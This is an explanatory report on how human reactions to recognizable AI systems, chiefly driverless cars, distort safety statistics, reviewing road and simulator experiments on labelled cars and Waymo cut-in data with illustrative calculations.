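# How Human Reactions to Recognizable AI Systems Bias Evidence About Their Safety

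## What a safety record measures when people know they are dealing with AI

Companies and regulators judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems partly by their safety records, which count the harm that occurs while people use them, such as crashes per million miles for a driverless car, harmful exchanges per million conversations for a chatbot, or damaging mistakes per task for a software agent. A safety record depends on how good the system is and on how people behave around it. People who can tell that they are dealing with AI often behave differently than they would toward a human in the same role.

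Suppose a driver on a freeway needs to change lanes, and the only gap is in front of an SUV with sensors on its roof and nobody behind the wheel. She might wait for more room because she doesn't know what the SUV will do. She might merge more tightly than she would in front of a human driver because she assumes a computer will always brake. Or she might merge as usual without noticing that the SUV is driverless. The SUV runs the same software in each case, but the risk of a crash differs, and any crash goes into the SUV's record.

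Developers know about this dependence. In *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles*, Tennant and Stilgoe (2021) drew on 50 interviews with developers, researchers and other stakeholders to argue that self-driving cars are much less self-contained than the word "autonomous" suggests. The cars' performance depends on maps, road markings, support staff and what other road users do.

### Recognition and reaction

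Recognizability is how easily people who encounter a system can tell from its label, appearance or behavior that AI runs it. Driverless cars have often been recognizable by appearance alone. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) used data from two fleets that stood out in traffic: Waymo's Jaguars had laser sensors on the roof and sides, and Lyft's Ford Fusions had sensor arrays on the roof and bumpers. But people can overlook a visible cue. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), a few cyclists noticed that the car had no driver in some rounds and became curious, confused or more careful. Many others noticed nothing unusual and treated it like any other car.

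The label effect is the change in people's behavior that comes from believing a system is AI, with the system's own conduct held fixed. Because it depends on belief, it can occur even around a car that is not driving itself. *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, described showroom cars in China with turquoise lamps, a color that some developers use to signal automated driving. These cars had only driver-support features and needed a human driver. A passerby who trusted the lamp would wrongly react as if AI were driving.

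The conduct effect is the change in people's behavior caused by how the system acts, whether or not they know it is AI. The same conduct can lead people to react in opposite ways, as in the on-ramp merging study in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025). Participants told the cars apart by color and complained about how the automated ones moved, with one citing "abrupt speed changes". One participant responded by speeding up and merging in front of the automated cars, while another became much more careful and let them go ahead.

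Traffic researchers often study the two effects together. Rahmani and colleagues, for example, use "behavioral adaptation" for any change in how people drive around automated vehicles compared with human-driven ones, which covers both effects. To separate them, researchers need an experiment like the one in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026), which varied the signs on a car and its driving style separately.

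People's reactions to AI systems include caution and deference. Caution means keeping more distance from a system, or taking more care around it, than one would with a human. Deference means following a system's lead or advice, or giving way to it, with less checking than one would give a human. In a British trial of small driverless vehicles on a shared path, published by TRL, pedestrians otherwise spread across the lane but tended to move to one side when a vehicle passed.

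Exploitation means taking advantage of a system's predictable restraint or known weaknesses. In China, for example, carmakers had fitted blue exterior lights to show that a driver-assistance system was on. According to Sixth Tone's *Out of the Blue* (2026), a state-affiliated standards institute said that other drivers were more likely to cut off or closely follow cars with these lights. The head of one car brand said that drivers cut in deliberately because they assumed the system would brake. Sixth Tone reported no figures behind either statement, so they are better evidence of what the industry believes than of how large the effect is.

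Hostility means obstructing or damaging a system because it is a machine, without trying to gain anything from the interaction itself. In 2016 the Volvo engineer Erik Coelingh predicted behavior close to this. He expected people to brake harshly in front of marked self-driving cars or put themselves in the way, and Volvo planned to leave its test cars unmarked, according to IBTimes UK's *Autonomous Volvos will look like normal cars to prevent bullying*.

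Observers cannot always tell which reaction they are seeing. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) found that drivers left less room when they pulled in front of Waymo cars than in front of human drivers, and offered two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car that will not contest the gap, or they may have learned, without thinking much about it, that the car brakes smoothly and reliably. Both could be true. The difference matters a good deal for a safety record because, under the second explanation, a short gap in front of a Waymo is less dangerous than the same gap in front of a human driver.

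### The harm rate as a sum

To see how reactions get into a safety figure, sort encounters into types, such as ordinary merges and close ones. Let p be the share of encounters that belong to a type, and h the chance of harm in one encounter of that type. The overall harm rate R is then

R = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

The shares add up to 1 and make up the encounter mix, which is the proportions of encounters that are easy, difficult or hostile. A safety record usually includes only R.

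Suppose there are just two types of encounter, ordinary ones that cause 1 harm per million and close ones that cause 20 per million. These numbers are invented to illustrate the size of the problem.

| How people react | Share of close encounters | Calculation | Harm per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they would to a human | 10% | 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 20 | 2.90 |
| With caution | 5% | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 | 1.95 |
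| With exploitation | 15% | 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 20 | 3.85 |

The system is the same in all three rows. Caution makes it look a third safer than it would if people treated it like a human, and exploitation makes it look a third more dangerous. Each percentage point of close encounters changes the rate by 0.19 per million, about 7% of the 2.9 baseline.

Shifts of this size can reverse or hide a real difference in safety. Suppose a human driver's rate is 2.90 and a system is 25% worse than the human in both types of encounter. If people are cautious around the system, its rate is 1.25 × 1.95, or about 2.44, so it appears safer than the human. If a system is 25% better than the human but people exploit it, its rate is 0.75 × 3.85, or about 2.89, so it appears to be no improvement.

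### Four ways for a reaction to enter the data

The table covers the simplest effect of recognition, a change in the shares. Recognition can also change the chance of harm within a type, who takes part in encounters, and which incidents get reported.

Within each type of encounter, the rate of harm depends on how people act once the encounter has begun. A driver who ends up close to a driverless car may watch it more carefully than she would watch a car with a human driver. If that cut the harm in close encounters from 20 to 12 per million, the overall rate would fall from 2.90 to 2.10, even if close encounters were just as frequent. But someone filming the car is not looking at the road. If that made ordinary encounters 50% more dangerous, the overall rate would rise from 2.90 to 3.35. An analyst who tracked only how often close encounters occur would miss both changes.

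Who takes part in the encounters is easier to overlook. Rahmani and colleagues describe earlier research that sorted drivers into believers and skeptics about automated vehicles, and only the believers followed such cars more closely. Suppose half of all drivers are careful, with 5% of their encounters close, and half are bold, with 15% close. Their combined rate of harm is the same 2.90 per million encounters as before. If two thirds of the careful drivers change lanes as soon as they see the sensors, bold drivers make up three quarters of the remaining encounters, and harm rises to about 3.4 per million encounters even though nobody has become bolder. But there are also a third fewer encounters, so harm per mile drops by about 22%. Avoidance makes the car look less safe per encounter but safer per mile, which is a good reason to check the denominator of any safety figure before comparing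 it with another.

Reporting practices change the number of recorded crashes without changing the harm done. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) explains that, since June 2021, a US federal order has required certain manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver-assistance systems. Two human drivers who scrape bumpers may settle on the spot, and the crash may never enter a database. The duty to report applies whether or not anyone recognized the car, but recognition probably widens the reporting gap, since a person who knows that a company's camera-covered robotaxi hit them has more reason to file a claim. If every incident involving the system reached the database but only half of those involving human drivers did, the system would show a rate of 2.90 and an equally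 safe human driver a rate of 1.45.

Underreporting can also make automated systems look safer than they are. The NTSB (2026), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, conducted a crash investigation involving Ford's partial automation, which a human must supervise. It criticized the lack of federal requirements for recording data and found that manufacturers did not know enough about crashes of such cars. The IIHS, an insurance industry research institute, has asked regulators to make crash reports for automated vehicles more consistent with other crash databases and to require standardized reporting of miles traveled. Rahmani and colleagues cite critics who warn that the automated cars' own sensors collected most of the driving data, which may bias what researchers see of other drivers.

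### Three questions for the same figure

Whether a reaction counts as an error in a safety record depends on what someone wants to learn from the record. Suppose a city's driverless taxi service has a rate of 1.95, and people there are cautious around the cars.

If the city asks how safe this deployment is now, the answer is 1.95. People's caution prevents injuries, so an analyst who "corrected" the figure to 2.90 would be reporting harm that did not happen. The figure does need correcting for unreported incidents, which still hurt someone, and for harm that falls outside the record, such as when a driver swerves away from a driverless taxi and hits a third car.

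The city may also want to know how safe the service will be once people are used to it or can no longer recognize it. The rate of 1.95 is a biased estimate of that. If people are cautious because the cars are new and this caution wears off, the rate will drift toward 2.90. If people then learn that the cars always yield, it could rise past 2.90 and approach 3.85. Jenness and colleagues thought most of the drivers they observed had probably never encountered such a vehicle before, and acknowledged that drivers might adapt as the vehicles become common.

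Changes in sensor design and regulation could make automated cars harder or easier to recognize. *Debate worth having*, published by the digital mapping company HERE, predicts that laser sensors will shrink until automated cars look like any others. Regulators disagree about marker lights. China barred the blue lights on new vehicles from July 27, 2026. In October, the US road safety regulator proposed allowing cyan lamps that identify driverless vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026). A draft United Nations regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS Marker Lamps* (2026), sets out requirements for similar blue-green lamps. The American lamps would be optional, so two companies with equally good software could have different safety records because only one fitted the lights.

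*Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) found that 86% of the British public and 78% of the American public wanted it to be clear when a vehicle is driving itself, compared with 46% of experts. The expert sample was only 80 people, most of whom the researchers knew or found through specialist forums. One argument against labelling these vehicles, which HERE repeats, raises the same problem this report examines, that if people act differently around a marked car, the data it gathers will change too.

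Finally, the city may ask how skilled the system is compared with a human in the same situations. Comparing its rate of 1.95 with the human rate of 2.90 would credit the software for other people's care. A fair comparison needs the same mix of encounters for both, which could come from reweighting the record or from a study that controls what people believe about the car. How to treat the conduct effect is less clear. If a car brakes so oddly that others keep cutting in, comparing it with a human in identical situations leaves out trouble that its own driving caused. It seems reasonable to count driving in a way others can easily interpret as part of driving well, and anyone who does so should remove the label effect but keep the conduct effect.

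### Why deference can push either way

Exploitation usually raises a harm rate, and caution usually lowers it. Deference can raise or lower it, because the outcome then depends on whether the system acts correctly. For example, a human driver at a four-way stop might wave a driverless car through without a second look. This resolves the conflict if the car has read the junction correctly, but if the car has overlooked a cyclist, the driver has cleared its path toward the cyclist.

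The same holds for advice. Suppose a chatbot's advice is wrong in 2 cases out of 100, and every wrong action does harm. People who follow it blindly suffer 2 harms per 100 cases. People who check it catch half of the errors, but they also reject 3% of the good advice and do something harmful instead, so they suffer 1 + 2.94, or about 3.9. If people defer to the chatbot but check the advice of an equally accurate human, the chatbot's record will look better. If both are wrong in 10 cases out of 100, blind followers suffer 10 harms and checkers 7.7, so the chatbot's record will look worse. With these numbers, following blindly and checking are equally harmful at an error rate just under 6%.

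Most systems are more reliable in some situations than in others, so the encounter mix affects their safety records. Suppose the chatbot is wrong on 2% of easy questions and 10% of difficult ones, and one question in ten is difficult. Deference then produces 2.8 harms per 100 questions, compared with about 4.3 with checking, even though it makes the difficult questions more dangerous. If people later bring the chatbot mostly difficult questions, deference will increase harms instead of reducing them.

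## Road experiments that labeled an ordinary car as self-driving

To measure a label effect in traffic, researchers have to make the same car look self-driving to some drivers and ordinary to others, without changing how it drives. One method is a disguise experiment, in which a human-operated system passes for AI or an AI passes for a human. Teams in the United States and the Netherlands each disguised an ordinary car, driven by a person, with equipment on the roof and the words "self-driving" on the side. A later section covers experiments in which other teams hid the driver to see how pedestrians react.

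### The Maryland highway study

Jenness and colleagues ran the American experiment on Maryland highways in 2019. Their car was a 2018 Cadillac with Super Cruise, a feature that steers and controls speed on some highways while a human watches the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, published the results in June 2026.

On some trips the car looked ordinary. On the rest it had a pod on its roof and signs reading "self-driving" and "automated vehicle", and a lit panel at the back of the pod read either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". The researcher at the wheel also switched between two driving styles. In the automated style, Super Cruise was on, the car kept strictly to the speed limit and the driver's hands stayed out of sight. In the manual style, the driver held the wheel high up, kept up with traffic at up to 5 mph over the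 limit and let the speed vary. The car made eight trips with each combination of the three appearances and two styles, for 48 in all.

This 3 × 2 design lets researchers measure the effect of the label by comparing signs within one driving style, and the effect of the car's driving by comparing styles under one sign.

An observer in the back seat watched drivers who passed on the left and noted surprised faces, gestures and glances at the car that lasted more than two seconds. Video gave the passing times, and sensors measured the gaps in front and behind. Jenness and colleagues counted a following car as tailgating if it stayed less than one second behind for at least 20 seconds. They counted a lane change as a cut-in if it left less than 0.6 seconds in front of the Cadillac, which is about 50 feet at 60 mph. Their counts give these rates:

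| What nearby drivers did | No signs | "Automation OFF" | "Automation ON" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the car for over 2 seconds | 35 of 1,200 (2.9%) | 354 of 1,246 (28.4%) | 404 of 1,312 (30.8%) |
| Looked surprised | 1 of 1,200 (0.1%) | 49 of 1,246 (3.9%) | 88 of 1,312 (6.7%) |
| Moved a lane further away while passing | 31 of 1,231 (2.5%) | 54 of 1,300 (4.2%) | 74 of 1,386 (5.3%) |
| Tailgated | 75 of 675 (11.1%) | 105 of 743 (14.1%) | 72 of 705 (10.2%) |
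| Cut in, among all who entered the lane ahead | 51 of 431 (11.8%) | 58 of 455 (12.7%) | 59 of 414 (14.3%) |

The clearest result is that 29.6% of passing drivers took a long look at the car in the two signed conditions combined, about ten times the share without signs. Drivers also took longer to pass when the car had signs, 5.5 to 6 seconds on average compared with about 4.5. People in 28 passing vehicles seemed to be photographing or filming the car, and nobody did so when it had no signs.

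Long glances away from the road are associated with a higher risk of crashing, as Jenness and colleagues point out, so the signs probably made ordinary passes a little more dangerous. But a driver staring at the Cadillac may well hit the car ahead of her, and that crash would not appear in the Cadillac's own record.

The share of drivers who moved a lane further away rose from 2.5% to 4.8%. They may have moved out of caution, or some may have wanted a better view. The increase is about two drivers in every hundred, too few to change the mix of drivers beside the car much.

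### Was it the label or the strange-looking car?

A car with a pod and large lettering would attract attention whatever the lettering said. The car looked almost the same whether its panel read ON or OFF, and long glances, passing times and lane changes away did not differ reliably between the two. Most of the reaction was therefore to something both versions shared, which could be the odd appearance or the words "self-driving". These two explanations are hard to separate without testing unusual signs unrelated to automation, as Jenness and colleagues suggest.

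The researchers report two differences between ON and OFF, and take them as evidence that drivers responded to the sign's meaning. One is surprise, at 6.7% for ON and 3.9% for OFF. But the observer who judged the drivers' faces knew which sign was lit. The team had planned for people who didn't know the condition to code the faces from video, but the cameras could not capture passing drivers clearly enough.

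The other difference is in tailgating, which radar measured without the observer's help. Drivers tailgated less when the panel read ON (10.2%) than when it read OFF (14.1%). (One summary table in the study has 663 where the separate counts add up to 633. Using 663 would make the first figure 9.8%.) This is weak evidence that people keep more distance from automated cars, because the rate behind the unsigned car was 11.1%, close to the rate with the panel ON. The OFF rate is the unusual one, and even its difference from the unsigned car's rate is small enough to be chance. The study also ran more than 30 significance tests at the 5% level, so one or two would probably come out positive even if the signs had no effect.

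### What the null result on cut-ins leaves open

Cut-ins matter most here for a safety record because they bring cars close together, and the car behind may not be able to avoid a collision. Jenness and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, but with the amount of evidence they had, they could have missed an effect. The counts show how large that effect could be.

Drivers cut in on 117 of 869 lane entries with signs and 51 of 431 without, or 13.5% and 11.8%. The difference is 1.6 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if someone repeated the study, is

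√(0.135 × 0.865 / 869 + 0.118 × 0.882 / 431) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about −2 to +5.5 points. At the bottom of that range, the signs reduced cut-ins by nearly a fifth. At the top, they raised them from 11.8% to about 17%, an increase of nearly half.

In the previous section's invented example, each extra percentage point of close encounters raised the harm rate by about 7%. At that rate, an increase at the top of the interval would make the same car look more than a third more dangerous. The study rules out a doubling of cut-ins, but it does not show that the label was harmless.

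The true uncertainty is probably even wider, because the calculation treats all 1,300 lane entries as independent. They came from only 48 trips, and cars on the same trip shared the same traffic. If the real difference were 1.6 points, a study would need roughly 13,000 lane entries, ten times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Driving style had a similar and equally uncertain association with cut-ins, with a rate of 13.9% in the automated style and 11.9% in the manual style. So the data cannot show whether never speeding leads to more cut-ins than labeling the car as self-driving.

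The design probably weakened the label's effect. A person sat in plain view in the driver's seat on every trip, wearing sunglasses and avoiding eye contact. On half of the "Automation ON" trips, that person was also visibly holding the wheel. Other drivers who noticed might have doubted the sign, so a car with an empty driver's seat could produce a stronger reaction.

The order of the trips is a smaller concern. Because the signs were hard to put on and take off, the team ran half of the unsigned trips first, then all of the signed ones, then the remaining unsigned trips. This order protects the comparison from a steady trend in traffic, but not from anything unusual about the middle weeks. The results also reflect first reactions, since nobody was testing automated cars in the Washington area at the time.

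### The Dutch field test

The Dutch experiment was more controlled but did not use natural traffic. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) recruited 18 men to drive their own cars along a quiet, straight road near Rozenburg. The men repeatedly encountered a Toyota Prius, which sometimes looked ordinary and sometimes had a fake laser sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side. The same professional driver drove the Prius every time, at the same target speeds, and lowered his hands on the wheel when the car was labeled as self-driving.

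Each run had three parts. First, the Prius approached at 40 km/h while the participant waited in a parking lot beside the road. He lowered his hand to mark the last moment when he would still pull out in front of it, and the time left before the Prius reached him was his critical gap. Then he followed the Prius at about 60 km/h. Finally, the Prius slowed down, which prompted him to overtake and pull back in ahead of it.

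Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the "self-driving" car, although its approach had not changed. Their average following distance stayed the same, as did the headway at the start of overtaking, the sideways distance while passing and the difference in speed.

Before the last three runs with the "self-driving" car, each participant read a short description of it. About half read that the car "tends to avoid risks by driving very safely", and the others read that it could not always fully detect its surroundings. After reading the favorable description, participants pulled back in front of the car with an average headway of 1.3 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds in the runs without any description. At 40 km/h, those headways are about 14 and 19 meters. The unfavorable description made no significant difference. Participants told the researchers they could see a driver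 who would take over if something went wrong, which may explain this result.

Critical gaps followed the same pattern. The average fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds in the group that read the favorable description, and only from 6.7 to 6.5 in the other group. But the first group started about two seconds higher, so its average had more room to fall. With nine men in one group and eight in the other, individual differences could also explain much of the result.

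### Who has to do the avoiding

Soni and colleagues noticed that the changes in driving all occurred in what they call the car's "forward field of view". When a driver pulls out or merges in front of a car, the car behind has to keep a safe distance. A driver who follows or passes the car is mostly responsible for that himself. On their account, people take more risks when they expect the automated car to avoid them, but drive as usual when they have to do the avoiding.

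This would explain a pattern that otherwise looks arbitrary. Believing that a computer brakes faster than a person does not help a driver who is behind it, since its quick reactions will not stop him from running into it. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing which measures had changed, so it needs a test on new data. Their null result for following was also weak, because the location sensors were accurate only to about 4 meters, which at 60 km/h is about a quarter of a second of headway.

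The gap measure has more serious limits. Participants signaled when they would pull out but stayed where they were, so they could signal boldly without risk. The researchers had also shown them pictures of the two versions of the car and explained how to tell them apart, which ensured that they would recognize each version and may have led them to think the difference mattered. Most participants worked in science, technology or engineering. The test shows that a label can change what drivers say they would do, and it gives some evidence from real overtaking. It provides little evidence of how often an ordinary driver would notice the label and act on it.

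Alhuraish and colleagues, who measure cut-ins in natural traffic, cite the Dutch test as evidence that drivers exploit a car's defensive driving. Soni and colleagues wrote more cautiously of "potential exploitation". Alhuraish and colleagues also say the test found shorter following headways, but drivers left a shorter headway only after overtaking, when the automated car was behind them.

### Believers and skeptics

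In the Dutch test, about half of the participants stayed further back from the "self-driving" car than from the ordinary one and the other half followed it more closely, a split that the average following distance doesn't show.

In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020) had ten drivers in China follow an automated car and a human-driven one, at steady speeds from 10 to 60 km/h and at changing speeds. According to Soni and colleagues' summary, drivers who believed in the technology followed the automated car more closely, skeptics stayed further back, and neutral drivers treated both cars the same. In a sample with equal numbers of believers and skeptics, these opposite reactions can average out, so that the label appears to have no effect.

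A study that reports only the average gap between cars can miss an increase in crash risk, because some drivers may move closer to the labeled car while others drop back. Suppose the risk of running into the car ahead is 2 crashes per million encounters at a headway of 1.5 seconds, and doubles with every 0.3 seconds of headway that a driver gives up. If half of drivers close up to 1.2 seconds and the other half drop back to 1.8, their crash rates become 4 and 1. The average headway is still 1.5 seconds, but the average crash rate has risen from 2 to 2.5. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever risk climbs faster as gaps get shorter, which seems likely for most close driving.

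It also matters whether drivers knew which car they were following. Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency*, note that Zhao's team controlled whether drivers could recognize the automated car by changing its appearance. They contrast this with an American field test by Rahmati and colleagues, in which the automated and human-driven cars looked the same. Drivers there still followed the automated car more closely. A label cannot explain that difference, so the cause was probably how the automated car drove, since its speed varied less.

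Prior trust may not fully explain the difference between believers and skeptics. In the Dutch study, participants who trusted the approaching car more accepted smaller gaps in front of it, whether or not it appeared to be self-driving. For the "self-driving" car, the correlation between trust and gap size was about −0.34 among the more aggressive drivers and −0.37 among the less aggressive. For the ordinary car, the correlations were about −0.33 and −0.32, although the first was not statistically significant. Participants also trusted the two versions of the car equally on average, yet accepted smaller gaps in front of the "self-driving" one.

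General trust may be too vague to ask about. A driver can doubt that a car will handle every situation well and still be sure it will brake for him. The favorable description raised the average trust rating only from 7.9 to 8.4, but it also told participants something specific about what the car would do.

### Simulator studies that found little

Simulators make it easy to change only a car's label. In *Effects of Marking Automated Vehicles on Human Drivers on Highways* (2020), Fuest, Feierle and colleagues put drivers behind an automated car on a simulated German highway and analyzed data from 38 of them. Each driver met the car in three situations, with and without a cyan light strip in its rear window. The strip had no significant effect on how closely people followed, how soon they changed lanes to pass, or how appropriate they thought the car's driving was.

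The car behaved strangely in all three situations. It stayed at 60 km/h after the end of some roadworks because no sign had lifted the limit, let car after car merge ahead of it in a traffic jam, and signaled a lane change that it never made. Fuest and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized the car as self-driving from its driving alone, in which case they didn't need the label to identify it. The participants were also always behind the car, where the Dutch account predicts little or no reaction.

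Participants gave more mixed accounts of their own behavior. Half said that they had behaved as usual around the marked car in the simulator, but only 18% expected to do so in real traffic. Most of the rest expected to take more care, while 6% said they would take more risks because they believed the car drives without errors. Before the experiment, Fuest and colleagues had also asked German driving instructors about the signs that mark a learner's car. Of the 40 who gave usable answers, 52.5% preferred to drive without the signs and 27.5% preferred to have them. Although learner signs have been in use for much longer than self-driving ones, the instructors still disagreed about their effect. Some had found that other drivers were more considerate toward a marked car, and others complained that people cut in too close.

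TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), part of the British GATEway project, had 60 drivers cross a simulated London junction through a line of 20 cars, with gaps that grew from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds. Automated cars made up either 20% or 80% of the line. Each had a roof sensor, mounted on a rack in the "high recognizability" version and directly on the roof in the "low" version. All the cars drove identically.

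Making the sensor more prominent did not change the gaps drivers accepted. They accepted slightly smaller gaps when most of the traffic was automated, 4.42 seconds on average compared with 4.62, but they did not seek out automated cars to pull in front of. Of the drivers who pulled into a gap, 18% pulled in front of an automated car when 20% of the cars were automated, and 82% did when 80% were automated.

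Two limitations weaken this evidence against a label effect. TRL had shown participants pictures of both sensor versions, and most found the automated cars easy to identify, so the comparison was between two recognizable cars. TRL also acknowledges that its test may have lacked the power to detect a small difference between pulling out in front of an automated car and a human-driven one.

In a second task, drivers stuck behind a slow car could pull out in front of a vehicle approaching in the overtaking lane or wait for it to pass. They pulled out in front of a human-driven car on 9 of 120 drives, a less recognizable automated car on 15 of 120, and a highly recognizable one on 21 of 120. TRL did not test this trend statistically because the numbers were small and four people accounted for nearly half of these maneuvers. The trend remains when those four are excluded, with counts of 4, 8 and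 14 out of 112.

Some participants may have recognized the approaching car only after it had passed, which would make the trend harder to explain as a label effect. Still, the trend appears where Soni and colleagues would expect a label effect. TRL's participants also scored high on patient and careful driving, and several said they would pull out in front of an automated car if they were in a hurry. Reddy and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Trende and colleagues that comes closer to testing whether people in a hurry do so. Its participants had read that automated cars drive so as to avoid collisions, and they accepted gaps in front of automated cars more often than in front of human-driven ones. Soni and colleagues report that this happened under time pressure.

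### When the label tells drivers which car drives how

The label in all of these experiments identified a car as automated but gave drivers little information about how that car would drive. Reddy and colleagues varied both whether drivers could recognize automated cars and how those cars drove. Their participants drove in a simulator at Delft University of Technology, first on a motorway and a regional road and then up to T-intersections where they had to join a busier road. Half of the other traffic was automated. In some drives the automated cars were yellow, so participants could pick them out, and in others they looked like the rest. One group met "less defensive" automated cars, which followed 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead, and another met "more defensive" ones, which followed 3.5 seconds behind.

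At the intersections, the gaps between cars came from the same range of 3 to 10 seconds in every condition, so any difference in how people reacted there had to come from the car's color or what they had seen earlier in the drive. The final analysis covered 95 drivers across all groups.

When the automated cars drove less defensively, the label had the opposite effect from the one in the Dutch field test. Drivers were less willing to pull out in front of a yellow car than in front of a human-driven one, although this result was significant only at the looser 90% confidence level. In the fitted equations, the reluctance applies to short gaps. For an anxious driver on the first drive, the estimated chance of accepting a 5-second gap is about 7% in front of a yellow car and 13% in front of a human-driven one. The two chances are equal at about 7 seconds, and at longer gaps the driver is more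 likely to pull out in front of the yellow car. Since short gaps are the dangerous ones, the label would still have reduced close encounters.

The evidence on the more defensive cars is mixed. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that critical gaps were smallest in front of recognizable, more defensive cars, which suggests that people took advantage of them. In the 2025 analysis, however, the model that best predicted people's choices used only gap size and not the car's appearance.

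*Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles* (Reddy, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that brings together the Delft experiments, suggests that drivers who cannot tell which cars are automated tend to imitate the traffic around them, accepting larger gaps among defensive cars and smaller ones among assertive cars. On this interpretation, drivers who can tell react according to how much they trust the automated cars, taking smaller gaps in front of those that have been driving defensively and larger gaps in front of those that have not.

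On this view, a label lets people apply what they have learned about one kind of car to the next car of that kind. The effects of a car's label and its driving therefore interact instead of simply adding up. The same yellow paint could raise the rate of close encounters for a company whose cars drive cautiously and lower it for one whose cars drive assertively, which would make the assertive company's software look better than it is.

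Drivers' reluctance to pull out in front of yellow cars could also affect the comparison with human drivers. Reddy and colleagues used their equations in a traffic simulation. When less defensive automated cars made up a quarter of the main road's traffic, making them recognizable cut their typical delay by 28% and raised that of the human-driven cars around them by 7%, probably because drivers joining the road chose gaps in front of human drivers instead of automated cars. Both changes amount to less than a second per car, and the simulation did not estimate crashes. But if close encounters change in the same way, recognition improves the safety record of automated cars and worsens that of the human drivers around them.

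### What would reconcile the results

The Dutch distinction between driving in front and driving behind explains a fair amount of the difference between the studies' results. Soni and colleagues found changes only in front of the car, while Fuest and colleagues looked only behind it and found none. The Maryland figures show a similar pattern. Cut-ins in front were somewhat more common when the car's panel was ON than when the car was unsigned (14.3% versus 11.8%), and tailgating was slightly less common (10.2% versus 11.1%), though chance could easily produce both differences.

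Whether a driver is in front of or behind the automated car cannot fully explain the different reactions. Zhao's believers and skeptics reacted differently even though both were following the car. Reddy's dissertation reports that simulator drivers wanted to stop closer behind a recognizable automated car than behind a human-driven one, especially if they trusted such cars, though Reddy still concludes that reactions are stronger in front. The Delft drivers who avoided short gaps were also in front of the automated cars, the same position in which the Dutch participants had become bolder.

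Drivers' beliefs about whether the car will yield would explain that last contrast. Someone who expects the car to yield can accept a smaller gap in front of it, but someone who has just watched similar cars drive assertively has no reason to expect that. For drivers behind the car, the relevant belief is whether it will brake smoothly or stop without warning. They can follow more closely if they trust its braking, or drop back if they don't, without trying to exploit the car.

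One experiment could test this by asking drivers what they expect an automated car to do, then having the same people merge in front of it and follow behind it, with and without the label. It would need real merges instead of hand signals, and a third sign such as "survey vehicle" to measure how much of the reaction is to the car looking odd. If the reaction depends on who is responsible for avoiding a crash, the label should affect drivers more when they merge in front of the car than when they follow it. If the direction of the effect depends on drivers' beliefs, only those who expect the car to yield should move closer in front of it. If the survey sign has the same effect as the self-driving one, drivers were reacting to a strange car, and much of the effect should fade as such cars become familiar.

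## How closely drivers cut in front of Waymo cars

Experiments with disguised cars yield few cut-ins; the Maryland team recorded 168 in 48 trips. Driverless fleets record the traffic around them all day. In May 2026, Alhuraish and colleagues used recordings Waymo released to compare 706 cut-ins in front of its cars with 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven cars. Drivers left a median gap of 7.58 meters in front of a Waymo and 9.57 meters in front of a human-driven car.

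No Waymo in the recordings looks like an ordinary car, though, so every driver who cut in front of one could have been reacting to its appearance, its driving or both. The 2-meter difference combines the label effect, the conduct effect and anything else that differed between the two sets of cut-ins, such as the road or the speed of traffic.

### Finding cut-ins in short clips

The recordings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. The dataset has more than 100,000 clips from six US cities. Each clip gives the positions of the Waymo and everything its sensors could track, ten times a second. Alhuraish and colleagues used 9.1-second versions of the clips and kept the 25,906 in which the Waymo drove at 18 km/h or more for at least five seconds.

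Their software then searched for cars that moved from the next lane into a target vehicle's lane. The target was the Waymo or any other vehicle within 75 meters of it. A lane change counted as a cut-in only if it took between 0.5 and 6 seconds and the merging car entered within 25 meters of the target and finished ahead of it, near the middle of the target's lane. Further conditions on speed and sideways movement excluded parked and barely moving cars. The software measured the gap from the merging car's rear bumper to the target's front bumper as the merging car crossed into the lane.

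| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap when the car behind was doing 40–65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the merging car | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage of the merging car | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |
| Median slowing of the car behind over the next 2 seconds | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h |

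The difference in gaps is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups overlap a lot. If you picked one cut-in from each group at random, the gap in front of the Waymo would be smaller about 57% of the time.

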